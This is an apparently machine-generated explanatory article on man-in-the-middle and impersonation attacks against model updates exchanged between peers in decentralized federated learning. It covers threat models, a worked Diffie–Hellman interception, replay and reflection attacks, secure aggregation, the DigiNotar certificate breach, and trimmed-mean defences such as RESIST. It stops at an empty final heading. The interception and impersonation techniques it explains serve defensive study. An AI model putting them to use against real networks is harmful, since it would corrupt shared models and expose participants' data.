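# Man-in-the-Middle and Impersonation Attacks on Model Updates Exchanged Between Peers

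## How do peers train a model together without a central server, and who could interfere?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many machines hold separately. Phones, hospitals or vehicles each train a copy of the model on their own data and share only the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment. Usually, a central server collects and combines these updates. Decentralized federated learning has no central server. The machines, or peers, send updates directly to one another, and each peer combines them itself.

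Each update crosses a connection between two peers. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone on that connection may read, alter or replace the update. An attacker may also impersonate a trusted peer and send an update of their own. The 2025 briefing *tech dispatch federated learning*, by the EU and Spanish data protection authorities, warns that attackers can modify updates on the devices or in transit, and calls for safeguards on both the devices and the links between them.

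### One round of training

In each round of ordinary federated learning, a server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its local data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results into the next model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that training on mobile phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to converge.

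Without a server, the network is a graph. The peers are its points, and a line joins two peers that exchange updates, which makes them neighbours. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe the round in three steps: each peer trains on its private data, exchanges updates with its neighbours, and combines what it received with its own model. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark for attacks and defences in such networks, put this into two equations:

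$$w_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} = \mathrm{LocalTraining}(w_{i,t},\, D_i,\, \eta)$$

$$w_{i,t+1} = \alpha\, w_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\left(\{w_{j,t+\frac{1}{2}} : j \in N_i\}\right)$$

Here $i$ is one peer and $t$ is the round number. $w_{i,t}$ is the full set of parameters of peer $i$'s model at the start of round $t$, and the half step marks the model after local training but before mixing. $D_i$ is the peer's private data, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each training step moves the parameters. $N_i$ is the set of peer $i$'s neighbours, and $j$ indexes them. AGG is the rule that combines the neighbours' models, in the simplest case a plain average. The peer gives its own model a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

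Suppose that after training, one parameter is 2.0 in a peer's own model, and 2.4 and 3.0 in the models of its two neighbours. The neighbours' average is 2.7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new value is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.35. The peer repeats this for every parameter, of which a neural network can have millions, and then starts the next round.

de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic Learning*, use a variant with no separate $\alpha$. A peer adds up its own model and all the models it received, then divides by their number. This is the same rule with $\alpha = 1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of models received.

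The weights determine how much one message counts. In the default network of Bouchiha and colleagues, each of the 20 peers has ten neighbours and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a plain average gives each neighbour's update a weight of 5%. In a ring, where every peer has two neighbours, the same $\alpha$ gives each neighbour's update a weight of 25%.

Theoretical work, such as *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), often collects these weights in a mixing matrix $W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to peer $j$'s model, and it is zero if no link joins the two. Designers prefer a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, because mixing then leaves the average of all the peers' models unchanged. Such a matrix can be hard or impossible to construct when links run in only one direction.

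Each peer keeps its own model throughout training, so there is never a single shared model, but repeated mixing makes the peers' models more similar. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* gives all peers identical initial parameters, while Bouchiha and colleagues start each peer from a different model because they consider that more realistic.

Neither equation refers to where a model came from. The peer uses whatever arrived under $j$'s name as $w_j$, so a separate mechanism has to establish that $j$ sent it and that nobody changed it on the way.

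### Fixed neighbours and changing partners

In the simplest design, the graph stays the same in every round. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) compares training methods for tissue images. In its six-node networks, each round takes 12 transmissions in a ring, 18 where each node has three neighbours, and 30 where every node is linked to every other. Each transmission carries a complete model. A server with six clients would also need 12 transmissions, six down and six up, but all of them would begin or end at the server.

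More links between peers bring the result closer to what a central server would compute. According to *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), federated averaging with one training batch per round is functionally equivalent to peer-to-peer training on a fully connected graph. But traffic on such a graph grows with the square of the number of peers, so peers in larger networks usually connect to only a few neighbours.

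In gossip learning, by contrast, each node's partners change over time. (The histopathology comparison also uses the word "gossip", but for exchange over a fixed graph.) *PEPPER* (2022), a recommender system built on gossip learning, traces the method to Ormándi and colleagues and describes its central component, the peer-sampling protocol. This protocol gives every node a list of peers to contact, called its view, and replaces some or all of those peers from time to time. Nodes do not have to synchronize. Each node periodically sends its model to the peers in its view. When a node receives a model, it merges that model with its own and trains the result on local data.

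The order in which peers train, send and average models differs between versions. In the random gossip procedure of *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (2021), a client trains its model, then sends the parameters at a random time to one randomly chosen neighbour. The receiver waits for a set number of models to arrive, averages them with its own, and trains again before sending its parameters on.

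de Vos and colleagues combine rounds with changing partners. In each round every peer sends its model to $s$ others, which it draws at random. They compared this with fixed graphs in a network of 96 peers that learned to classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. After 3,000 rounds the changing network reached 65.3% accuracy, against 63.4% for a fixed random graph. A badly shaped fixed graph, two halves with only two links between them, reached 61.8%.

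Changing partners therefore helps training, at least in this experiment, but it makes peers' identities harder to manage. In a fixed network, a peer can store its neighbours' keys before the first round and ignore everyone else. In the simulation of 10,000 peers by de Vos and colleagues, with $s = 13$, a peer received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds. However, those models could come from any of the other 9,999 peers, and the receiver could not choose which. The sampling protocol also needs protection, since anyone who controls a peer's list of contacts influences whom that peer learns from.

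### What the server did for security

In ordinary federated learning, the server selects clients that meet its requirements and can turn away a machine it does not recognise. Peers have no such server, so somebody has to build access control separately. Gabrielli and colleagues write that peers are responsible for their own security and privacy, and that if designers impose no access control, or faulty access control, any malicious actor can join and tamper with the training.

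Key management is also simpler with a server. Each client only has to recognise the server, and the server can hold a key for each client. Without a server, if all peers may talk to each other, $n$ peers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 15 for six peers and 4,950 for a hundred. Each peer must be able to check the identity of every possible partner and notice when a partner's key is no longer valid.

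A server also receives all the updates of a round and can compare them, for instance to find one that lies far from the rest. Bouchiha and colleagues point out that no participant in a fully decentralized network has this global view. A peer in a ring sees only two updates besides its own, and it cannot tell whether a neighbour sent the same model to the peer on that neighbour's other side. Some systems with a server also restrict its view through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a server can inspect individual updates only without such a mechanism.

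*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) avoids using a coordinator to start training rounds because a compromised one could suppress or fabricate the start signals. Instead, each peer works out the start of round $k$ from its own clock as $t_k = t_{\text{start}} + k\Delta$, where $t_{\text{start}}$ is the agreed start time and $\Delta$ is the length of a round. The peers also share a random seed, which lets them all compute the same changing graph without exchanging messages about it.

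Peers in such a scheme must still agree on the starting time, the interval and the seed. Every serverless system must also settle who chooses the model, the algorithm and its settings, and who investigates when something goes wrong. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a central authority may still set up the task, in which case participants would need to trust it to some degree. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* assumes an honest setup, as the main earlier studies do. The term "decentralized" therefore describes the training, and often gives little indication of who enrolled the peers.

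A central server can crash, corrupt the model, or extract private information from updates. Removing it ends those dangers, but *UnlinkableDFL* (2026), a design for hiding who sends what in peer-to-peer training, argues that decentralization moves privacy risks to the exchange between peers rather than removing them. Without a server, more machines receive individual models, and any of them may try to infer something about the sender's training data.

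### Four threats to the exchange

In *Mitigating communications threats in decentralized federated learning through moving target defense*, Martínez Beltrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) drew up a threat model for this exchange, then built and tested a security module against it. They distinguish passive attackers, who listen, from active ones, who manipulate data, introduce false information or disrupt the channel. Either type may be internal (a compromised or malicious participant) or external (someone outside the network).

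Their model names four threats:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Information at risk | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Monitors traffic, or infiltrates a peer, to obtain sensitive data | Model parameters, network structure, roles of peers | High |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts the exchange between two peers and may alter it or insert false data | Communication patterns, roles of peers | Critical |
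| Network mapping | Works out who exchanges updates with whom, to prepare more precise attacks | Network structure, model architecture | Low |
| Eclipse | Isolates one peer or a group from the rest of the network | Activity periods, network structure, roles of peers, communication patterns | Critical |

A peer's role may be to train, combine updates, relay messages or stand idle. An attacker who knows the roles can pick the peer whose failure would cause the most disruption.

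An observer can learn several items in the table without reading a model. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues define the frequency of communication from peer $i$ to peer $j$ as the number of messages from $i$ to $j$ divided by the number of all messages in the network. An observer can estimate this by counting messages, even if every message is unreadable, and can estimate activity periods from the timing of traffic. According to Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, such patterns could help an attacker anticipate a peer's behaviour and impersonate a trusted peer.

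The importance ratings deserve some caution because the paper's experiments simulate only an eclipse attack, and so do not show that interception does more harm than mapping. The entries also overlap. A man in the middle can do everything an eavesdropper on the same link can, including read model parameters, though the table lists those parameters only under eavesdropping. An attacker can also use interception to carry out an eclipse attack. The table has no row for impersonation, which the text describes as something that stolen information makes possible.

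### Three kinds of attacker

The attacker's position matters more for choosing a defence. Suppose an honest peer A sends an update to an honest peer B.

An attacker on the link changes the message after A has sent it. Both peers follow the protocol, and inspecting their machines would reveal no fault. If they later compared records over a trustworthy channel, A's copy of the sent update would differ from B's copy of the received one. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study of training under such link attacks, illustrates this with a network in which two connections are under attack but no node is compromised. The attacker may move to other connections as training proceeds.

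An impostor doesn't need a message from A. The impostor opens a connection to B under A's name, or answers one that B meant for A, and B records the update as A's. Comparing the two peers' logs would show that B received something A never sent. An attacker on the link between A and B can also be an impostor, by answering each peer in the other's name.

A dishonest member uses its own identity and valid credentials. It may have joined with bad intentions, or someone may have taken over its machine. Its update reaches B exactly as sent, so the records at both ends match, and the harm is in the update's content. Researchers call a participant that may send arbitrary messages, whether through malice or a fault, a Byzantine peer. Bouchiha and colleagues study such an attacker, which by default controls 15% of the peers and can poison their training data or manipulate their updates, but cannot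 change the graph.

A Byzantine peer and an attacker who controls communication links can have the same effect on training, because the receiver's averaging rule can get the same numbers from either. Fang and colleagues treat the Byzantine peer as a static special case of their link attack, since an adversary who always controls the same peer's outgoing links can deliver anything that a Byzantine peer could have sent. The difference matters once peers check the origin of messages, because such a check can expose a changed or forged message but not a harmful update from its rightful sender.

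Internet security has long made a similar distinction between attacks on the communications channel and attacks from the machines at either end. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, lists replay, message insertion, deletion, modification and man-in-the-middle among the active attacks. Its threat model assumes that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" (quoted in the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*) and generally that the machines at both ends are uncompromised. In a memo on broader threat models, Arkko considers that last assumption too narrow and wants designers to protect systems against compromised or malicious endpoints too, although this is difficult. Decentralized training has to account for both kinds of attack, since every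 endpoint also contributes to what the others learn.

An attacker who steals peer A's secret key can pass the same checks as A, so peer B has no cryptographic way to tell them apart.

### The cryptographic tools

Protecting an update has three separate aims: keeping its content secret, showing that it is unchanged, and showing who sent it. Different basic tools serve different aims.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same value. A peer can hash a model it receives and compare the result with a hash it already trusts. A hash sent with the model proves little, because anyone who replaces the model can also replace the hash with one that matches.

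Shared-key encryption, also called symmetric encryption, uses the same secret key to scramble a message and to restore it. It is fast enough for large models, but the two peers must first agree on a key that nobody else knows. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the usual method.

A message authentication code is a short value that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. The receiver repeats the computation, and a match shows that someone with the key produced the message and that it has not changed since. If a group shares one key, the receiver cannot tell from the code which member produced the message.

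Public-key methods give each peer a public key to share and a matching private key to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Peers often use this slower method to send a shared key, then encrypt the model with that key. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues combine AES with the public-key method RSA in this way.

To create a digital signature, the sender uses their private key to compute a short value from the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of that private key signed exactly this message. Unlike a message authentication code, a signature can be checked by people who cannot produce one.

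A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular identity. The signer is a certificate authority, a party the peers agree to trust to sign certificates. Without a certificate or similar assurance, a peer that receives a public key labeled as A's cannot tell whether the key belongs to A.

Encryption alone achieves only the first of the three aims. It hides a message's content but does not show who sent it or whether it was changed. Anyone can use B's public key, so an impostor can encrypt a false update for B as easily as A can encrypt a true one, and both will decrypt without error. Some shared-key methods also let an attacker change an encrypted message without being able to read it. The receiver then decrypts it to different numbers and cannot tell from the model parameters themselves that they were changed. Modern protocols therefore combine encryption with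 an authentication code, and they use signatures and certificates at the start of a connection to establish who owns the keys.

Martínez Beltrán and colleagues list encryption as a protection against man-in-the-middle attacks. In their design, it provides this protection only because a controller also authenticates each node when it joins and issues its certificate. The controller thus does a job that the server used to do, although it takes no part in averaging the models.

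## How can an attacker get between two peers or pass for one of them?

Two peers that have never been in contact must agree on an encryption key over a network that an attacker may control. Key agreement methods can keep the key secret from someone who only listens, but they alone do not show either peer who the other is. In the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), van Oorschot warns that anyone who sets up a key without being sure of the other party's identity may be communicating with, or through, someone else.

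### A key shared with the wrong party

Diffie–Hellman key agreement, invented in 1976, lets two parties create a shared key by exchanging numbers that anyone may read. They start from a public prime $p$ and a public base $g$. Each party picks a secret number, raises $g$ to that power, divides the result by $p$ and sends only the remainder. The notation "mod $p$" stands for this remainder.

A University of Texas lecture by Young, *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, uses $p = 23$ and $g = 5$. Peer A picks the secret 6 and sends $5^6 \bmod 23 = 8$. Peer B picks the secret 15 and sends $5^{15} \bmod 23 = 19$. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

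$$19^6 \bmod 23 = 8^{15} \bmod 23 = 2$$

Both get 2 because both computed $5^{6 \times 15} \bmod 23$. A listener sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but neither secret. With such small numbers, the listener could try every possible secret. Young suggests a prime of about 300 digits and secrets of at least 100 digits. He estimates that the best known algorithms would then need longer than the lifetime of the universe to find the secrets.

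Now suppose that an interceptor controls the link and picks the secret 13, which gives the public number $5^{13} \bmod 23 = 21$. The interceptor keeps A's 8 and passes 21 to B, then keeps B's 19 and passes 21 to A. Everyone continues with the usual arithmetic:

| Calculation | Between A and the interceptor | Between the interceptor and B |
|---|---|---|
| By the peer | $21^6 \bmod 23 = 18$ | $21^{15} \bmod 23 = 7$ |
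| By the interceptor | $8^{13} \bmod 23 = 18$ | $19^{13} \bmod 23 = 7$ |

A's key is now 18, B's key is 7, and the interceptor has both. When A encrypts an update with 18, the interceptor can decrypt it, read or change the parameters, and encrypt the result with 7. B decrypts it without an error. A message authentication code does not help if its key comes from the same exchange, because the interceptor can compute a valid code for the changed update. The peers would notice only if they compared their keys or public numbers over a channel that the interceptor does not control.

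Using larger numbers does not help against this attack, because the interceptor never has to work out A's or B's secret and does no harder arithmetic than an honest peer. *An Interesting Application*, a mathematics text in which the interceptor also uses a single secret with both peers, finds no obvious way to stop the attack within the algorithm.

The peers can prevent this by authenticating the public numbers. In the Station-to-Station protocol, which van Oorschot describes, each peer signs both the number it sent and the number it received. B would sign 19 and 21, but A would expect B's signature on 21 and 8. The interceptor could not forge that signature. A must already have B's genuine signature key or a certificate for it.

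Peers therefore need some trustworthy information before their first exchange. Van Oorschot notes that people usually supply it by other means. For example, a bank posts a PIN to a customer, or a browser maker builds the keys of certificate authorities into its software. A peer whose partners change needs this assurance each time it contacts a new one.

### Where an attacker can intercept traffic

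*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) describes several positions from which an attacker could interfere with training traffic. It covers systems with a central server, but updates between peers cross the same kinds of network.

The last link between a device and the internet is often wireless. An attacker on that link has to be near the device, which makes it hard to reach peers spread over many places. An unencrypted public Wi-Fi network is an easy target, since anyone within range may be able to insert themselves into a connection.

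Routers, which forward traffic between networks, may be harder to compromise, but one router can carry the messages of many peers. An attacker who controls it doesn't need to be close to any of them.

Attackers can also reroute internet traffic. The internet consists of separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. A false announcement can draw traffic into a network that would not normally carry it. Some network operators don't need to reroute traffic because it already passes through their equipment. Severi and colleagues consider a government or company that exploits such a network in a region where a particular group of users lives, for example to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language.

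Some systems send messages through relays, which may be computers run by other participants. Severi and colleagues consider these slightly easier to compromise than routers because they are typically ordinary host machines. Relays can be hard to avoid. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) note in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that phones generally cannot connect directly to each other and depend on a server to pass messages between them. In a serverless network, other peers may have to relay these messages, and one of those peers may be the attacker.

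An attacker's position on the path determines which peers they can reach, but it does not by itself let them read or change protected updates. Van Oorschot does not count forwarding a message unchanged as a successful attack. Whether the attacker can alter an update unnoticed depends on how the peers authenticated their keys, but an attacker on the path can drop messages even if the keys are good.

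### Weak identity checks

Impersonating A requires no place on the path if B accepts weak evidence of identity.

A network address does not reliably identify one machine, so B can mistake an attacker for A if it treats every message from A's address as A's. In *Black Tulip*, an investigation of a large interception of web traffic, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) counted victims by address and warned that the result was very rough, because several users can share one external address and one user can appear under several. The attacker in that case also hid behind other machines' addresses. In a training network, someone on the path between A and B can answer messages sent to A's address, and a different machine may receive the address after A gives it up.

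A name written in the message is even weaker evidence of who sent it, because anyone can write that name. Encrypting the message with B's public key does not help identify the sender, since anyone can do that too.

Many systems give members an access token, a secret string that they present when they connect. Anyone who copies the token can present it too. Sending a hash of the secret instead does not solve the problem, because an attacker can record the hash and send it again later (a replay attack) without learning the secret.

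In a better check, B sends a new random number as a challenge, and A returns a hash computed from that number and their shared secret. An attacker can't reuse an old answer because the number is different each time. But the secret must be hard to guess. If it is an ordinary password, an attacker who records one challenge and its answer can test guesses offline.

A badly designed challenge can let an impostor in even when the secret is strong. In a reflection attack, van Oorschot explains, the impostor sends a peer's own challenge back to it in a second conversation and uses the peer's answer in the first. This matters in decentralized training because peers often both open and answer connections, using the same secret in both roles. The protocol can prevent the attack by including the answering peer's name in the hash, so that one peer's answer cannot pass for another's.

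Asking the other side for a password does not expose a man in the middle either. If A asks for B's password, the interceptor can pose as A, ask B for it, and pass on the reply. Van Oorschot compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves into the other game, so that the grandmasters unknowingly play each other.

Some protocols check identity at the start of a connection without creating a key for the messages that follow. Van Oorschot warns that an attacker may be able to take over such a connection after the check. A peer that proves its identity when it joins, then sends unprotected updates for hundreds of rounds, is exposed to this attack in every round. Van Oorschot advises authenticating the other party and establishing the key in a single protocol, then using that key to protect everything sent afterwards.

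An attacker can also exploit the way peers find one another. If A asks a directory for B's address and accepts an unverified reply, anyone who can forge the reply can choose A's partner. Internet name lookups have a similar weakness. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the attacker in the case they investigated most likely placed false answers in name servers, which then returned them to users until the answers expired. A forged reply should do little damage if A next checks a certificate for B, because the false partner cannot prove that it is B. But if the directory supplies both B's address and B's key, and A has no other way to check the key, a single forged reply can give A a false address and a matching false key, and A will accept the attacker as B.

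### Masked updates rely on the same keys

The standard secure aggregation method, by Bonawitz and colleagues, reveals only the sum of the updates. It still needs reliable identities to protect them from interception, because its protection depends on Diffie–Hellman keys.

Each pair of users agrees on a random mask. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the results. Bonawitz and colleagues write the basic form as:

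$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

Here $x_u$ is user $u$'s update, $y_u$ is the masked version, and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that users $u$ and $v$ share. The users are numbered, and their numbers determine which of the two adds the mask and which subtracts it. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number $R$.

For example, three users have the updates 4, 7 and 5, with $R = 100$. Users 1 and 2 share the mask 10, users 1 and 3 share 3, and users 2 and 3 share 6. User 1 sends 4 + 10 + 3 = 17. User 2 sends 7 − 10 + 6 = 3. User 3 sends 5 − 3 − 6 = −4, which becomes 96. The server adds 17, 3 and 96 to get 116, and the remainder after dividing by 100 is 16, the correct sum of 4, 7 and 5.

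A real update may have millions of values, so sending a full mask to every partner would use too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair uses Diffie–Hellman to agree on a short seed, and both users expand it into the same long mask. The server passes the public keys between users, so it can act as the interceptor. If it poses as users 2 and 3 to user 1, it knows the masks 10 and 3 and can recover user 1's update: 17 − 10 − 3 = 4.

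The full protocol adds a private mask for each user. Users split the secrets needed to remove masks into shares and exchange these shares in case someone drops out. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a dishonest server posing as all the other users would receive the shares too, and could still recover the update.

They assume a public key infrastructure, which ties each user's name to a key, to prevent this. Users sign the keys they send through the server, and the others check the signatures. The server can no longer add or change messages between users, though it can still withhold them or misreport who has dropped out. An extra round of signed messages guards against false dropout reports. Without the infrastructure, the security argument holds only if the server forwards the first set of keys honestly.

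The running times that Bonawitz and colleagues published do not include this protection. For their prototype, they assumed that the server follows the protocol, and they left out the signatures, the extra round and the key infrastructure, which they expect to add only slight overhead. *DisAgg* (2026) still describes the original method as using an authenticated key exchange between every pair of clients. In a later variant, SecAgg+, each client exchanges keys with only some of the others, which reduces the number of keys to check.

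Peers still need to authenticate each other when there is no server. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts pairwise masks to networks of peers and again creates the seeds with Diffie–Hellman. It relies on a standard mathematical assumption to show that an eavesdropper cannot distinguish the shared secrets from random numbers. An attacker who intercepts and replaces the public keys does not need to break that assumption. The replacement also gives the two honest peers different seeds, so if their masked updates arrive unchanged, the masks do not cancel and the sum is wrong.

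Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that a key infrastructure may only move the problem to the organisation that runs it, which could collude with the server or be attacked itself, and that a valid key does not make its owner trustworthy. Gilbert proposes that clients add random noise to their updates, which requires no trust in anyone's keys. The noise helps protect an update's privacy, but a receiver still cannot tell who sent the update or whether someone changed it.

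### The DigiNotar case

Certificates let peers check keys without meeting first, if the certificate authority does its job. In 2011, an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority whose certificates were trusted by browsers around the world. Hoogstraaten and colleagues, from the security company Fox-IT, investigated the break-in for DigiNotar and the Dutch government.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates that it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. The attacker used it for weeks, until someone published its contents on 28 August.

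The false certificate let the attacker's machines pass as Google's. Investigators found 298,140 affected network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others in a sample belonged to services that relay or disguise users' traffic. The count comes from requests that browsers sent to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid, so it omits older browsers that didn't make this check. The check didn't protect users at first, because nobody had yet revoked the certificate.

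Gilbert writes that the compromised authority issued the certificate to the Iranian government. Hoogstraaten and colleagues report only that several traces pointed to an attacker in Iran and that the purpose appeared to be spying on people there.

Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. The software might also have produced false certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones. Revoking only the known false certificates was therefore not enough.

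On 1 September, a change to DigiNotar's validity service effectively revoked all the remaining false certificates. De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)* that software makers went further and blacklisted every DigiNotar certificate, and that the company went bankrupt. This also disrupted Dutch government services that used DigiNotar certificates, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* indicates. After a similar break-in, a training network with a single authority would have to either keep accepting doubtful certificates or exclude each peer until it has a new certificate.

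Google's Chrome browser had an additional safeguard. A reader's comment under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) quotes a statement that Chrome detected the false certificate and so protected its users. It also quotes a description of Chromium 13, the open-source software behind Chrome, in which only a very small group of authorities could vouch for Gmail. Browsers normally let any trusted authority vouch for any website, so one authority's failure can affect every website. Peers can apply the same restriction as Chromium by accepting only the authority that enrols members of their own network.

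Chrome and Safari now expect evidence that an authority has submitted a website's certificate to public logs, where the website's owner can look for certificates they never requested.

### Evidence from real deployments

The DigiNotar case is a documented interception of web traffic, but the evidence for model updates comes from experiments and from attacks on other networks, including peer-to-peer ones. Severi and colleagues describe their 2022 work as the first study of how attackers on the network affect federated learning. They tested three datasets of images and text, and concentrated on attackers who drop updates. They cite research on Bitcoin, payment networks and connected cars to argue that such attacks are feasible.

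Bitcoin is the closest comparison because its participants also exchange data without a central server. It helps show that attackers can reach peer-to-peer traffic, but it is of little use for judging what they could do to a model. Bitcoin participants can check a transaction against fixed rules, but no rule gives peers the correct value of a model parameter.

Surveys of federated learning recognise interception as a threat. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, write that a "middleman" may replace or tamper with information in transit, but they cite no incident when they introduce this threat. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, screened 2,002 papers and selected 217. Their searches covered attacks, defences and software frameworks, so the selection reflects what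 researchers have studied more than what has happened to working systems.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that peers are safe. The working systems that Li and colleagues list, such as Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri, are examples of federated learning in general, a term the survey uses for training with a server unless it states otherwise. Networks in which peers exchange updates directly may so far have offered attackers fewer targets. A successful interception would also be hard to notice, since both peers would see a normal encrypted connection.

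## What happens to the models when updates are altered in transit, and can peers filter out the damage?

Suppose that one parameter has the value 1.0 in a peer's model. The peer has four neighbours. Three of them send 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0. The fourth also sends 1.0, but an attacker on the link changes it to 50. The peer then averages its own value with the four that arrived:

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 50}{5} = 10.8$$

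Without the attack, the average would have been 1.0. Each value counts for a fifth of the average, so the attacker can shift the average by any amount if they change the message by five times that amount. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that a single bad neighbour can drive a peer's average to any value, and that the false information then spreads through the network.

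The damage spreads even if the attacker changes only this one message. In the next round, the peer sends 10.8 to its neighbours. A neighbour that has the value 1.0 and receives 1.0 from three others computes (4 × 1.0 + 10.8) / 5 = 2.96. A round later, a peer with no link to the original victim may compute (4 × 1.0 + 2.96) / 5 ≈ 1.39. Nobody altered these later messages, so checking them for changes in transit would not detect the damage.

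Repeated mixing dilutes a single error, and local training moves the parameter back towards values that fit the data. But if the attacker delivers 50 in every round, only local training counteracts the error. Mixing alone will eventually bring every peer in a connected network to 50, because that is the only value at which all the averages stop changing.

### Attacks on links and attacks by peers

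Fang and colleagues write an altered message as the original plus a change:

$$m'_{ji}(t) = m_{ji}(t) + \zeta_{ji}(t)$$

Here $m_{ji}(t)$ is the message that peer $j$ sends to peer $i$ at time $t$, $m'_{ji}(t)$ is what arrives, and $\zeta_{ji}(t)$ is the attacker's change. In the example, $m$ is 1.0 and $\zeta$ is 49. The change can take any value and may depend on the original message, so the formula also covers an attacker who replaces the whole message.

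The attacker's strength, $b$, is the largest number of attacked incoming links at any one peer at any one time. In a network of 50 peers, $b = 1$ allows up to 50 attacked links at once, one into each peer.

Fang and colleagues count only the links under attack at the same time. If a peer has ten neighbours and the attacker targets a different incoming link in each of ten rounds, $b$ remains 1. If every link ever attacked were treated as permanently bad, all ten would count as bad and no filter could help. Fang and colleagues do not claim that a moving attack does more harm than the worst fixed one.

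Researchers studied honest machines connected by unreliable links before anyone applied the idea to decentralized learning. In *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures*, Tseng and Vaidya (2014) studied machines that try to agree on a number while an attacker alters or drops messages on a changing set of links. They limit the attacker to $f$ links in the whole network, while Fang and colleagues apply the limit to each peer separately. The same value of $f$ therefore describes a much weaker attacker in Tseng and Vaidya's model.

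Fang and colleagues convert a Byzantine peer into a fixed set of attacked links. A peer with ten neighbours becomes ten such links, but $b$ is still 1 because each neighbour receives one false message.

They call this conversion "purely analytical", and the two attacks differ in what the network loses. With a Byzantine peer, training can only aim for the model that best fits the honest peers' data. When an attacker alters messages on a link, the sender's data still count, and its genuine updates may reach other neighbours and influence the rest of the network through them.

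### How RESIST filters updates

RESIST, the training method that Fang and colleagues propose, works in blocks of $J$ steps. In each of the first $J-1$ steps, every peer sends its model to its neighbours and combines what it receives using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. In the last step, each peer updates its model once using the gradient computed on its own data. Peers exchange no messages in that step, so an attacker on the links has nothing to alter. With $J = 11$, peers exchange and filter models ten times for every gradient update.

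The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. A peer sorts its neighbours' values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest with its own:

$$w_i^{(k)} \leftarrow \frac{1}{|N_i| - 2b + 1}\left(w_i^{(k)} + \sum_{j \in C_i^{(k)}} w_j^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $w_i^{(k)}$ is parameter $k$ in peer $i$'s model, $|N_i|$ is the number of peer $i$'s neighbours, and $C_i^{(k)}$ is the set of neighbours whose values remain after trimming.

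In the example, the neighbours' sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. With $b = 1$, the peer drops 0.9 and 50 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and its own 1.0, which gives about 1.03. The peer always keeps its own value, since it never crossed a link. For the next parameter, the peer may drop values from a different pair of neighbours.

*BRIDGE* (2019) introduced an earlier method against Byzantine peers that trims in the same way before each gradient step. RESIST with $J = 2$ follows this pattern, filtering once per training step. A larger $J$ brings the peers' models closer together before local training makes them diverge again.

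Each extra filtering step requires another exchange of complete models. If a model has one million four-byte parameters and a peer has 24 neighbours, the peer receives 96 megabytes per exchange, or 480 megabytes per training step with $J = 6$. Fang and colleagues note that the extra filtering is worthwhile mainly where computing gradients takes more resources than sending and filtering models.

### What a false value can still do

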